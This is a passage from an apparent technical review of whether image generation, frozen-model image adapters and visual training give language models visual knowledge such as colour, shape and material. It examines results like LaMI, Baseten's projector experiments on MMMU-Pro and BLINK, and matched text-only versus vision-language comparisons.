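At test time, LaMI weights each picture by how well it matches the text. Let fᵢ be CLIP's matching score for picture vᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With k pictures, the probability of the next word t is

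p(t) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ fᵢ · p(t | text, vᵢ) + (1 − fᵢ) · p(t | text) ]

Take one picture and some invented numbers. Asked for the colour of a black-footed ferret, the language model alone gives "black" a probability of 0.5 and "brown" 0.3. With a picture of the animal, "black" gets 0.1 and "brown" 0.7. If the matching score is 0.6, the results are

brown: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

black: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

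and LaMI answers "brown". If the score is only 0.2, "brown" gets 0.38 and "black" 0.42, so the original answer stands. The two are equal at a score of 0.25.

Yariv and colleagues use the ferret's colour as one of their examples. Llama 3 on its own answered "black", probably because of the name. With one of three generated pictures, "black" scored slightly higher than "brown" (0.077 to 0.056), but "brown" scored higher with the other two (0.24 to 0.027 and 0.15 to 0.023), and LaMI answered "brown".

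The weighting protects against pictures that do not match the text, but not against pictures that match it and are still unhelpful. "Sword of Damocles" is one such failure case. The phrase means a danger hanging over someone, but an image generator is liable to draw an actual sword, and CLIP may well rate that picture an excellent match. The same would apply to a convincing picture of a ferret in the wrong colour.

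### How much LaMI gains, and from what

LaMI raised GPT-2's accuracy from 32.4% to 72.5% on Memory Color and from 44.5% to 66.8% on ViComTe's shape questions. In an ablation, early fusion, which adds the picture before the language model has finished processing the text, lowered shape accuracy from 44.5% to 40.3%. BLIP-2 and MAGMA both add the picture at the input, which may partly explain why they failed on shape. But no one has tested late fusion with their encoders and training data, and ViComTe's shape questions are easier than ImageNetVC's.

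The benefit was much smaller for better language models. On visual commonsense, LaMI improved GPT-2 by 8.3 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 3.0. The larger model may have already learned most of the answers from text. LaMI's small vision encoder might also be unable to supply what a better language model still lacks.

LaMI also uses far more computation than a plain language model, because it generates six pictures and makes a prediction with each. Yariv and colleagues therefore included an equal-compute control, in which the text-only model uses the extra computation to make several attempts at the answer. This control can show whether extra input helps more than extra attempts, but not whether that input has to be a picture.

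Another control replaced the picture's vectors with CLIP's embeddings of the text, so the system received no picture. This version gained 2.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the full system, so about half of the improvement didn't need a picture. CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned images, so its embeddings may contain some visual knowledge, as Z-LaVI's result with CLIP alone also suggests. The new fusion layer may also have learned from the words of its training captions, which often state colours. This control doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gain.

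Generating pictures worked better for LaMI than retrieving them. When Yariv and colleagues replaced generation with VaLM's retrieval method in the GPT-2 version, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.5% on Memory Color and from 69.2% to 62.8% on Color Terms. But BLIP-2 did about equally well with generated pictures and pictures from a web search, so LaMI's advantage may come from a weakness in VaLM's retrieval rather than from generation itself.

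*Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes IMAGINE, a system that answers everyday reasoning questions, such as how to butter toast. It uses small trained layers in a frozen language model and one picture per question. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 77.9% with generated pictures and 77.8% with retrieved ones. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds per question, while retrieving one took less than a second.

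The best earlier system of the same size, which used only text, scored 75.1%. But IMAGINE also had more training questions. When Park and colleagues restricted it to the knowledge base used by another text-only system, it scored 74.7%, only 0.8 points above that system. Most of the remaining gain came from adding question sets and removing implausible ones, so pictures can't account for all of it. Park and colleagues also chose the best balance between text and picture for each benchmark, which somewhat inflates the scores.

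With one language model, IMAGINE's pictures led to a correct answer on 41.1% of the questions in one benchmark and to a wrong answer on 5.6%. With another model, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Language models therefore vary a lot in how much they rely on pictures, even under the same method.

### When the question already has a picture

Generated pictures are much less helpful for questions that already come with an image. *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of a vision-language model and an image generator on ten tasks. The vision-language model writes a short request for a helpful picture, such as an enlarged part of a chart. The generator draws it, and the model then answers given both the original and the new picture. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average, and fell in 106 of the 130 comparisons.

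The largest losses, 21.0 points on average, were on VSTAR, which asks about small objects in detailed photographs. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the generator replaced a small blue stool with a large white one. They examined a sample of failures and attributed 66% to the request, 28% to the drawing and 6% to the final answer.

Another test kept the request fixed and changed only the picture that accompanied it. On VSTAR, one model scored 60.2% with the request alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7% with a generated picture, so most of the drop came from the generated content rather than from adding a second image. On the 43 questions where the request was to enlarge part of the photograph, a crop of the original gave 72.1% and a generated version gave 51.2%.

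This does not contradict the gains of LaMI or BLIP-2. A picture of any typical ferret can help answer a question about the usual colour of ferrets. But the colour of the stool in a particular photograph is already visible there, so a generator can only copy it or get it wrong.

One task in the study is closer to LaMI's situation because its questions are hypothetical, such as whether an object would fit in a certain place, and the original image doesn't show that scene. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 combinations, by up to 23.8 points. But for one of these combinations, Yu and colleagues compared the generated picture with the written request alone and found that the picture added only 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to 8.6, so writing the request may have helped the model more than seeing the result did.

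Better image generators might change this, but perhaps not by much. In *FlowBench* (2026), a model was right 55.7% of the time when it answered directly, but 50.7% when it first predicted the outcome of a motion, drew it and answered from the drawing. *FlowBench* attributes the drop to the poor quality of the drawings. *MentisOculi* (2026) reports that models often fail to benefit even from correct pictures. When Yu and colleagues supplied correct helper pictures for three kinds of puzzle, accuracy rose by only 2.1 to 5.1 points.

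### Knowledge or recognition?

BLIP-2's gain of 18.9 points on colour more likely came from the pictures it was shown than from visual training that taught it what colours things are. A relevant photograph usually contains the answer, so a system could report that the tail in a picture of a goldfinch is black without having learned anything about goldfinches. In the controls, the gain disappeared when BLIP-2 received no picture or an irrelevant one, and VaLM lost its advantage on colour in the same way.

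The results can also be explained without assuming that the system connects the picture to facts learned from text. The question already names the goldfinch, so the picture isn't needed to identify the bird. The picture could still help the language model retrieve something it had learned, just as five text examples did for materials. This effect would be hard to distinguish from reading the answer off the picture, and none of these experiments tested for the difference.

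LaMI is a less clear case, because its user supplies only text. If it correctly answers "brown", the information came from weights somewhere in the system, so the whole system arguably stores more visual knowledge than Llama 3. But the knowledge of what a ferret looks like is mostly in the image generator, which LaMI's developers did not train, and the language model gets it from the generator's output.

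A sharper test would use pictures that contradict what is usual, such as a goldfinch with a blue tail. A system that reads the picture should answer "blue" rather than the "black" it would give from stored knowledge. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such images in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* and found that current models still struggle with it. Evidently, models don't always report what a picture shows. ImageNetVC doesn't expose this weakness, because its typical and visible answers are nearly always the same.

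## Image-removal tests on frozen models from 4 billion to 743 billion parameters

The experiments on visual properties mostly used small language models. Lee and colleagues at Baseten's research lab attached a projector to six language models with 4 billion to 743 billion parameters, and later to a seventh, GLM-5.3. Images raised the largest model's accuracy by 14.5 points on hard academic questions, but by only 1.8 points on questions that involve several pictures.

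The language models are four sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion), GLM-5.2 (743 billion) and GLM-5.3. Training changed only the projector, which has about 50 million weights. The language models and the encoder from Kimi K2.6 stayed frozen.

### Two stages of training

The first stage is supervised. Lee and colleagues gathered images from 13 public sources and had Kimi-K3, a model that accepts images, write 131,072 conversations about them. Training adjusted the projector to make Kimi-K3's answers more probable. Because the answers had empty reasoning sections, the systems largely stopped reasoning about images.

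The loss of reasoning lowers scores on academic questions but has little effect on simple perception questions. After this stage, the 14-billion-parameter system scored 33.2% on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of academic questions, with its reasoning mode off and 44.5% with it on. On simple perception questions about single images, it scored 49.7% with the mode off and 49.4% with it on. The smaller models rarely reasoned even with the mode on. Only 19% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses on MMMU-Pro contained reasoning, compared with 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

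The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the system writes several responses to a problem and training makes the better ones more probable. The problems are 16,384 competition mathematics questions, each drawn as an image. The text of the prompt only asks the system to solve the problem in the image, so it can't succeed without reading the picture. For the Qwen3 models, the reward for a response y is

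R(y) = valid(y) · [0.25 · format(y) + 0.25 · reason(y) + 0.5 · correct(y)]

Each term is 1 or 0. The first, valid(y), is 1 only if both the reasoning and the final answer contain something, so a correct answer without reasoning earns nothing. The system writes eight responses to each problem, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all eight responses contain well-formed reasoning but only two are correct. Those two earn 1.0 and the others 0.5. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so the correct responses get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the two correct responses more probable and the other six less probable.

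If all eight responses receive zero reward, none is better than average, so the projector gets no training signal from the group. The system therefore has to produce some reasoning by chance before it can learn to produce more. In Baseten's earlier run with GLM-5.2, a single response with reasoning was enough to make reasoning more frequent, and the reward then rose quickly.

### What the benchmarks test

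*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The images include charts, tables, diagrams, chemical structures and photographs, and most questions have four options. Ninety final-year students answered 900 of the questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but without the internet. The best scored 88.6% and the worst 76.2%.

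Some MMMU questions don't require the image. One asks for the five stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure, and one option lists them in their natural order, from attachment to the bursting of the cell. A text-only Llama 3 model chose that option after noting that it could not see the figure.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to remove such questions. They had four text-only models attempt each question ten times, and dropped the question if at least three models were right more than half the time. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the usual number of options from four to ten, and removed another 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images. The final 1,730 questions are harder to answer from text, but the filter could only remove questions that 2024 models could answer without the image.

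BLINK tests perception with as little academic knowledge as possible. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, turned 14 tasks from computer vision into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer at a glance. Some of the tasks are:

- Spatial relation asks whether a claim about the positions of objects is true.
- Relative depth asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera.
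- Relative reflectance asks which of two marked points lies on a darker surface, regardless of the lighting, or whether they are about the same.
- Visual correspondence asks for the same point of a scene in a second photograph.
- Semantic correspondence asks for the matching part of a different-looking object.

People averaged 95.7% on BLINK, where random guessing gives 38.1%. GPT-4V, the best model Fu and colleagues tested, scored 51.3%. They also gave a text-only GPT-4 detailed captions in place of the images. It did no better than guessing on BLINK but reached 47.2% on MMMU, only 9.6 points below GPT-4V with the images. A system can therefore do fairly well on MMMU if its adapter passes on roughly what a good caption would contain, while BLINK questions require details that captions usually omit.

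### Scores with and without the images

The table shows the percentages that Lee and colleagues report for their two largest systems. Without images, a system with a frozen language model is just the language model.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GLM-5.2: without, with images | Nemotron-3-Ultra: without, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6, 71.4 | 60.9, 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3, 56.8 | 39.7, 56.9 |
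| BLINK, single image | 41.9 | 41.7, 50.9 | 41.2, 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8, 39.6 | 38.1, 46.9 |

The margins of error are between 2.3 and 3.4 points, so the gains on the first three benchmarks are too large to be due to the choice of questions. Without images, both models did no better than guessing on BLINK, as they should on a test of perception. On MMMU-Pro, GLM-5.2 without images scored more than three times the guessing rate. In 2024, GPT-4o mini scored 39.9% on the same ten-option questions with the images. The benchmark's filter for questions that can be answered without images is evidently now too weak for current language models.

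Blind scores also change the interpretation of progress since 2023. BLIP-2 scored 34.0% on MMMU's test set. MiniGPT-4, which connects a vision encoder to the language model Vicuna through a linear projector, scored 27.6%. The next table uses MMMU's validation set because Lee and colleagues tested their systems on 805 of its 900 questions.

| System | Language model alone | With adapter and images | Difference |
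|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 33.3 | 26.8 | −6.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 32.1 | 35.4 | +3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 with projector | 63.6 | 71.4 | +7.8 |

GLM-5.2 with its projector scored 36.0 points higher than BLIP-2. The difference between the language models alone accounts for 31.5 of those points, and GLM-5.2's larger benefit from images accounts for the other 4.5. MiniGPT-4 did worse with the images than Vicuna did without them. Its prefix may have disrupted the language model's ability to answer exam questions, as learned prefixes changed the style of answers in other frozen systems.

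Lee and colleagues mention that other researchers had blamed the weak results of small adapters on limited capacity. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since BLIP-2's query module has nearly four times as many weights as the projector for GLM-5.2.

### How the size of the language model matters

The four Qwen3 models are better for comparing sizes because Lee and colleagues trained them all with the same data, encoder and settings. The table gives accuracy with images and with the reasoning mode on, before and after reinforcement learning.

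| Language model | MMMU-Pro: before, after | BLINK, single image: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 26.5, 31.9 | 43.4, 44.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35.6, 41.3 | 49.6, 47.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 44.5, 45.3 | 49.4, 49.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 44.4, 43.4 | 49.9, 52.6 |

Accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by 13.4 points from the smallest model to the 14-billion-parameter one. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy without images stayed roughly flat across these sizes, so the larger models must have benefited more from the images. The encoder was the same and the projectors were similar in size, so the most likely reason is that larger language models make better use of the information they receive. Reinforcement learning added more than five points for the two smallest models and almost nothing for the others, which had mostly kept their ability to reason.

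The 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 14-billion one on MMMU-Pro, but it might have with more training. Its error didn't fall sharply until around step 1,100 of 2,048, compared with step 700 for the next two smaller models, and it ended slightly higher than the 14-billion model's.

GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra scored about 12 points higher than the best Qwen3 model on MMMU-Pro. However, they were trained differently from the Qwen3 models and could write responses of up to 131,072 tokens, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3. Without the images, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3%, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with them. Its lead could come from greater knowledge or longer reasoning rather than from better use of the images. On single-image BLINK, where knowledge and long reasoning matter less, GLM-5.2 scored 1.7 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, despite being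 23 times as large.

GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra have nearly identical scores (56.8% and 56.9%), and Lee and colleagues infer that the limit lies in the task and not in the language model. This seems wrong. GLM-5.3 later reached 62.9% with an adapter trained by the same recipe, though under slightly different test settings. According to Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.6*, the model that the encoder was taken from scores 79.4%, so neither the benchmark nor the encoder can be holding the frozen systems below 60%.

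The gap of more than 20 points between Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 with its projector can't be attributed to freezing alone, because the language models also differ and the tests may too. MMMU-Pro's official overall score averages the ten-option questions with a version in which the question appears only in a screenshot or photograph, on which nearly all models score lower. Lee and colleagues report only the ten-option score. If the figure for Kimi K2.6 includes the screenshot version, the gap on the ten-option questions is probably larger.

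### Which questions benefit

Images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on single-image BLINK by 24.4 points on spatial relation and 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on object localisation, which asks which of two boxes fits an object better. The projector can't compare patches, so the gain on relative depth means that the encoder, the frozen language model or both together can.

On relative reflectance, images lowered GLM-5.2's accuracy by 14.1 points, from 42.5% to 28.4%. Random guessing gives 33.3%, but a model can beat that without images if one answer is correct more often than the others and it keeps choosing that answer. Four models tested by Fu and colleagues all scored exactly 46.27% on this task, which is unlikely unless each gave the same answer to nearly every question. GLM-5.2 may have lost its 14.1 points simply because it stopped favouring a common answer once it was given images.

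GLM-5.2's 28.4% on the BLINK reflectance task is not reliably below the guessing rate, because the task has only about 130 questions. The score gives no sign that the model could judge reflectance. This is the BLINK task closest to the colour and material of surfaces. It is difficult because the brightness of a point in a photograph depends on the light as well as the surface, so a white wall in shadow can look darker than a grey wall in the sun.

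The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 41.0% on reflectance with images, about the same as without them. Lee and colleagues describe this as a conflict between visual information and the language prior, the answer the model tends to give from text alone. However, a projector that passed on no usable information about reflectance would produce the same result.

The benefit also varied between subjects in MMMU. In accounting, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, and in art it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues explain that images help when they contain data that the question doesn't repeat, and do nothing when general knowledge is enough. This is plausible, but each subject has only about 30 questions, so the rise amounts to six questions and the fall to two.

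On BLINK tasks with several images, 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses contained no answer the scoring program could identify, compared with 1.7% without images. The program replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right at the average guessing rate of 37.1%, the identifiable answers were right about 41.6% of the time. Most of the failure would therefore remain even if every response were properly formatted.

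The training data for GLM-5.2 contained only single images, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge at any model size without suitable data. But Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 8.8 points higher with the images than without them on the same tasks, even though 30.0% of its responses had no identifiable answer. By the same calculation, it was right on about 51% of the rest. The ability to compare images therefore seems to have emerged to some extent in one of the two largest systems.

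### What 1,000 examples can repair

A projector trained on general conversations may omit information that the encoder supplies. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of a single task, keeping everything else frozen, and repeated this separately for nine tasks. They combined the pictures for each question into one image and counted the option with the highest probability as the system's answer. With this method every answer can be identified, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on BLINK in percent.

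| Task | Guessing | GLM-5.2: before, after | Qwen3, 32 billion: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 25.0 | 26.2, 56.4 | 26.2, 53.5 |
| Visual similarity | 50.0 | 57.8, 84.4 | 59.3, 79.3 |
| Art style | 50.0 | 53.8, 76.9 | 47.0, 70.9 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25.0 | 23.7, 40.3 | 26.6, 28.1 |
| Object localisation | 50.0 | 47.5, 63.1 | 45.9, 59.0 |
| Functional correspondence | 25.0 | 23.8, 33.8 | 19.2, 16.9 |
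| Relative reflectance | 33.3 | 27.6, 35.8 | 29.9, 41.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.0 | 50.7, 56.7 | 46.7, 57.3 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 40.0, 45.8 | 40.8, 37.5 |

The gains on visual correspondence, similarity and art style are large. The encoder and the language model had not changed, so the encoder's features must already have contained information that the original projector did not make usable. The projector's training, rather than its size, limited performance on these tasks. Performance on visual correspondence was still below the human score of 99.4%.

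Other tasks improved much less. GLM-5.2 scored barely above guessing on reflectance. Qwen3 reached 41.8%, but this could again come from favouring a common answer. On functional correspondence, which asks for a point that serves the same purpose on another object, GLM-5.2 gained 10 points on BLINK but lost 2.8 on held-out examples made the same way as the training examples, so the gain may be chance. On jigsaw, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 81.6% on held-out examples but by only 6 points on BLINK, so the system had mostly learned the particular kind of puzzle it was trained on.

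Training on one task didn't harm the others, and in eight of the nine runs with GLM-5.2, accuracy on the remaining 13 tasks rose by between 2.5 and 7.4 points. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, such as seeing several pictures combined into one image and answering without reasoning. Training on the same questions with the wrong pictures would have shown how much, but Lee and colleagues report no such control.

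### Removing the colour

Lee and colleagues also tested how much GLM-5.3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro depends on image quality. They added random noise, brightened the images and reduced the colour. The table shows some of the results.

| Images | Accuracy (%) | Change from the originals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.89 | – |
| None | 41.85 | −21.04 |
| Moderate noise | 63.24 | +0.35 |
| 1.5 times as bright | 62.20 | −0.69 |
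| Half the colour saturation | 63.87 | +0.98 |
| Greyscale | 63.82 | +0.92 |
| Severe noise | 41.29 | −21.42 |
| 12 times as bright | 45.23 | −17.48 |

Lee and colleagues used 180 of the 1,730 questions to choose the levels in the last two rows, so those rows use only the other 1,550. The original images gave 62.71% on those 1,550 questions.

When severe noise nearly destroys the picture, the projector still sends vectors to the language model, but accuracy falls to about the same level as with no image. The 21-point benefit must therefore come from what the images show, not from the mere presence of image vectors.

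Lee and colleagues present the greyscale result as evidence of robustness, but it also shows that MMMU-Pro scores depend little on colour. Removing all colour caused no measurable drop. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.98 to +2.83 points, so colour accounts for at most about one of the 21 points that the images add. Presumably most of the charts, tables and diagrams remain readable in grey. An adapter that passed on no colour could have scored almost as high, so good results on MMMU-Pro are very weak evidence that a system can see colours, let alone that it knows what colours things usually have.

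The average could still hide losses in a few subjects where colour matters, such as art or medicine, if other questions became easier by chance. In a separate experiment on GLM-5.2's internal vectors, the model usually named the colour of a pictured dog correctly, so the result does not mean that colour fails to get through the projector. Lee and colleagues did not use ImageNetVC, which is a far more informative test of colour and material than MMMU-Pro.

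### Other frozen systems of 2026

Baseten's earlier projector for GLM-5.2 was trained on 66,000 images and scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 56.8% for the later version. The small difference fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that the benefit of projector training levels off early. In their experiments, training on 1.2 million captioned images worked no better than training on less than half as many. However, they trained the language model afterwards, which could have hidden differences between projectors.

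Baseten also tested the earlier system on a photograph of Stephen Hawking, whose name appeared nowhere in the projector's training data. The system gave the right name 26% of the time, and its most common wrong answers were Einstein, Feynman and Oppenheimer. Evidently the image vectors conveyed that the man was a famous physicist, and sometimes enough to tell which one, while the name came from the language model's training on text. The result comes from a single picture, but it resembles Frozen's answer about the Wright brothers.

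A community project attached the encoder of Google's Gemma 4 to an unchanged GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, reports that the system answered 468 of MMMU's 900 validation questions correctly (52.0%) with its reasoning mode on, but gives no score without images. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GLM-5.2 without images correctly answered about 512 of 805 of these questions (63.6%), so it would have done better than the system with images even if it had failed the other 95. The two tests used different settings, possibly including the amount of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that the images did harm. But the 52.0% score alone is no evidence that they helped.

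### How far the results generalise

Lee and colleagues ran each main experiment only once. Their margins of error account for the limited number of questions but not variation between training runs, so small differences, such as the one between the two largest Qwen3 models, may not be repeatable. All the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't test how well the systems can write a description of an image.

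Another limitation is that Lee and colleagues tested only one encoder. Moonshot AI had made it for Kimi K2.6 by further training an encoder that Google released in 2023. Its features may therefore suit language models unusually well, and an encoder never trained for this purpose might give worse results with the same projector.

The projector's training text also came from a multimodal model, Kimi-K3, whose answers pick out what is relevant in each image and may teach a projector more than ordinary web captions would. The language models in these experiments had no visual training of their own, but the training recipe relied on three models that did. Kimi K2.6 supplied the encoder, Kimi-K3 wrote the conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved the mathematics problems from their images to provide reference answers for reinforcement learning. The results show that a small projector can connect a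 frozen language model to a well-prepared encoder, but leave open whether a developer could do equally well with captioned images and no help from existing multimodal models.

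## Text-only tests of models after visual training

Visual training can add to a language model's stored visual knowledge only if it changes the weights or adds layers that act on text, so most of the models in this section are not frozen. The fairest comparison tests a vision-language model and the text-only model it started from on the same questions, without pictures.

Visual training has raised small models' scores on questions about colour by ten points or more, but training on captions without the pictures can produce a similar improvement. When larger models are compared with matched models that had no visual training, scores usually differ by a few points, and it is hard to tell whether the pictures caused the difference.

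### Early gains on colour, shape and material

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, built the ViComTe benchmark to test five kinds of visual knowledge. They used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had labelled the objects and their attributes, to count how often each kind of object had each colour, shape and material, and how often two kinds of object appeared together. They took the most frequent attribute as the right answer, such as "blue" for the sky. For size, they sorted nouns into five classes, from tiny (a pill) to huge (a mountain), and paired nouns from different classes.

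Zhang and colleagues compared BERT with Oscar, a vision-language model that has BERT's architecture and learned from captioned images. Both models had to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "The sofa is made of ...". The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller version of each model, averaging its predictions over several wordings. In the rows marked "tuned", they replaced the written prompt with input vectors they trained for each model and each kind of question.

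| Model | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Oscar | 24.0 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| BERT, tuned | 47.4 | 76.1 | 45.2 |
| Oscar, tuned | 67.9 | 81.3 | 66.2 |

With written prompts, Oscar led BERT by 46 points on shape, but tuning the prompts reduced the lead to five. BERT must have had trouble with the wording of the shape questions, since the tuned prompt raised its score from 6.7% to 76.1% without changing its weights. Some of that rise may come from the tuned prompt biasing BERT towards the most common shapes in the training examples. On colour and material, Oscar still led by about 21 points after tuning.

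When Zhang and colleagues used each model's probabilities to separate larger things from smaller ones, BERT was right 80.0% of the time and Oscar 79.5%. Oscar's predictions of which objects appear together matched the photographs better than BERT's, but both correlations were very low (0.10 for Oscar and 0.05 for BERT before tuning, 0.13 and 0.11 after).

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, found a similar pattern with a larger model, KOSMOS-1. They trained this 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on plain text, captioned images and illustrated web pages. For comparison, they trained a text-only model on the same plain text. The two models share an architecture and much of their training data, but they are not strictly matched. The table shows both models' accuracy in percent on questions asked without pictures.

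| Model | Memory Color | Color Terms | Relative Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 61.4 | 63.4 | 92.7 |
| KOSMOS-1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 94.2 |

Memory Color has 109 objects, so with a gain of 14.7 points, KOSMOS-1 gave the right colour for about 16 more of them than the text-only model. The gain on size is about seven of 486 pairs, which could easily be chance. The text-only model had little room to improve on size. It already did better than VaLM, which scored 85.0% on the same test with the help of retrieved pictures.

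KOSMOS-1 did not outperform the text-only model on language tasks in general. Across eight text benchmarks, with no worked examples, KOSMOS-1 averaged 60.5% and the text-only model 61.1%. On PIQA, which asks practical questions about everyday objects, KOSMOS-1 scored 72.9% and the text-only model 73.2%. The benefit of KOSMOS-1's extra training data seems to have been fairly specific to colour.

### Pictures or captions?

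The gains could come from the captions' wording rather than from the pictures, as with adapters that process text. People write captions to describe what is visible, so captions may have less reporting bias than other text.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training CaptionBERT, a model with BERT's architecture, from scratch on text from Oscar's training data, without the pictures. The scores below are higher than those in the earlier ViComTe table because here an answer counts as correct if the model gave it for any of the wordings.

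| Model (accuracy in percent) | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.8 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Oscar | 59.8 | 89.3 | 74.6 |
| CaptionBERT | 70.0 | 91.4 | 54.6 |

CaptionBERT did better than Oscar on colour and shape without being trained on any pictures, so the text of the captions is enough to explain Oscar's lead over BERT on these two properties. CaptionBERT was no better than BERT on material, so Oscar may have learned about materials from the pictures. Oscar's advantage on material could also come from combining captions with ordinary text, since it started from BERT's trained weights, while CaptionBERT was not trained on ordinary text.

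Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the captions and the pictures matter. They base the claim about pictures on Oscar's colour rankings, which matched the human ratings that Paik and colleagues collected more closely than CaptionBERT's did. Oscar could have had an unfair advantage on ViComTe because its training data included Visual Genome. However, CLIP, which learned from unrelated web images, did about as well as Oscar when Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors.

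A fairer control starts from BERT and continues its training on the text that accompanies the images. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, did this with the text used to train LXMERT, an early vision-language model. They used two tests:

- Memory Colors is the colour test also used for KOSMOS-1, here with 13 different wordings.
- Visual Property Norms contains 6,541 visual features that people had listed when describing objects. For example, 29 of 30 people mentioned that a fern is green, and 17 that a cherry has a stalk.

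On Memory Colors, the version of BERT trained on LXMERT's text did better than LXMERT. It came second among eight models, behind a vision-language model that can predict image features from words. On Visual Property Norms, it nearly matched the best vision-language model. Hagström and Johansson conclude that text written about images may replace the images.

Hagström and Johansson also mention a weakness of their comparison. The vision-language models normally received a picture during training, so they may do worse without one even if they have stored the relevant facts. This especially affected LXMERT, which cannot run in its usual form without image features. They had to remove its whole image-processing branch.

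Of every 1.2 million tokens in KOSMOS-1's training, 0.7 million came from captioned images and illustrated pages. The text-only model it was compared with seems not to have been trained on any of the text from these sources. KOSMOS-1's gain on colour is real, but it doesn't show that the knowledge came from the pictures, because it could have come from the extra text.

### The same fact in different words

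The results of these tests often change considerably with the phrasing of the question, which should not happen in a test of stored knowledge. BERT and Oscar were both better at completing "is larger than" than "is smaller than" (about 80% against 67%), although the two phrases require the same knowledge. Tuning the prompt improved accuracy on colour but lowered BERT's accuracy on "larger" from 80.0% to 69.9%.

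The wording of a prompt can change which model appears to know more. With written prompts, the smaller Oscar beat the smaller BERT on colour by 12 points, but the larger BERT beat the larger Oscar by 13 points (30.3% to 17.1%). Hagström and Johansson found that every model's score varied greatly between wordings, and that the text-only model trained on LXMERT's text might have come first on Visual Property Norms if they had worded the prompts differently.

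Averaging over many wordings helps if they are about equally natural for both models. But visual training changes which kinds of sentences are familiar to a model. A model trained on captions may score higher on a short, descriptive prompt because the prompt resembles a caption, rather than because the model has more visual knowledge.

### Small differences in larger matched pairs

Newer language models can answer ordinary questions, so odd sentence templates are less of a problem. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models, including several matched pairs. Its main test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 1,000 about vision and 400 about hearing, touch, taste and smell. The questions are supposed to be easy for someone who can imagine the situation but hard to answer from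 facts stated in text. In one, the model must pick the fruit with the roughest skin, and in another, the direction the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation.

People answered 86.0% of the questions correctly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, though all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the four matched pairs, with the text-only score before the vision-language score.

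| Matched pair | All questions | Vision | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3, 41.6 | 32.6, 35.3 | 52.4, 57.6 |
| Mistral 7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0, 45.6 | 31.4, 35.9 | 71.9, 70.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.4, 51.0 | 39.9, 41.7 | 73.1, 74.3 |
| Qwen2 72B, Qwen2-VL 72B | 62.3, 63.9 | 52.8, 54.5 | 86.3, 87.5 |

All four vision-language models did better overall, by 2.32 points on average, but Yang and colleagues see no clear advantage. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on how small a difference the test can detect.

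Suppose that exactly one of the two models in a pair is right on a share d of the n questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about

√(d / n)

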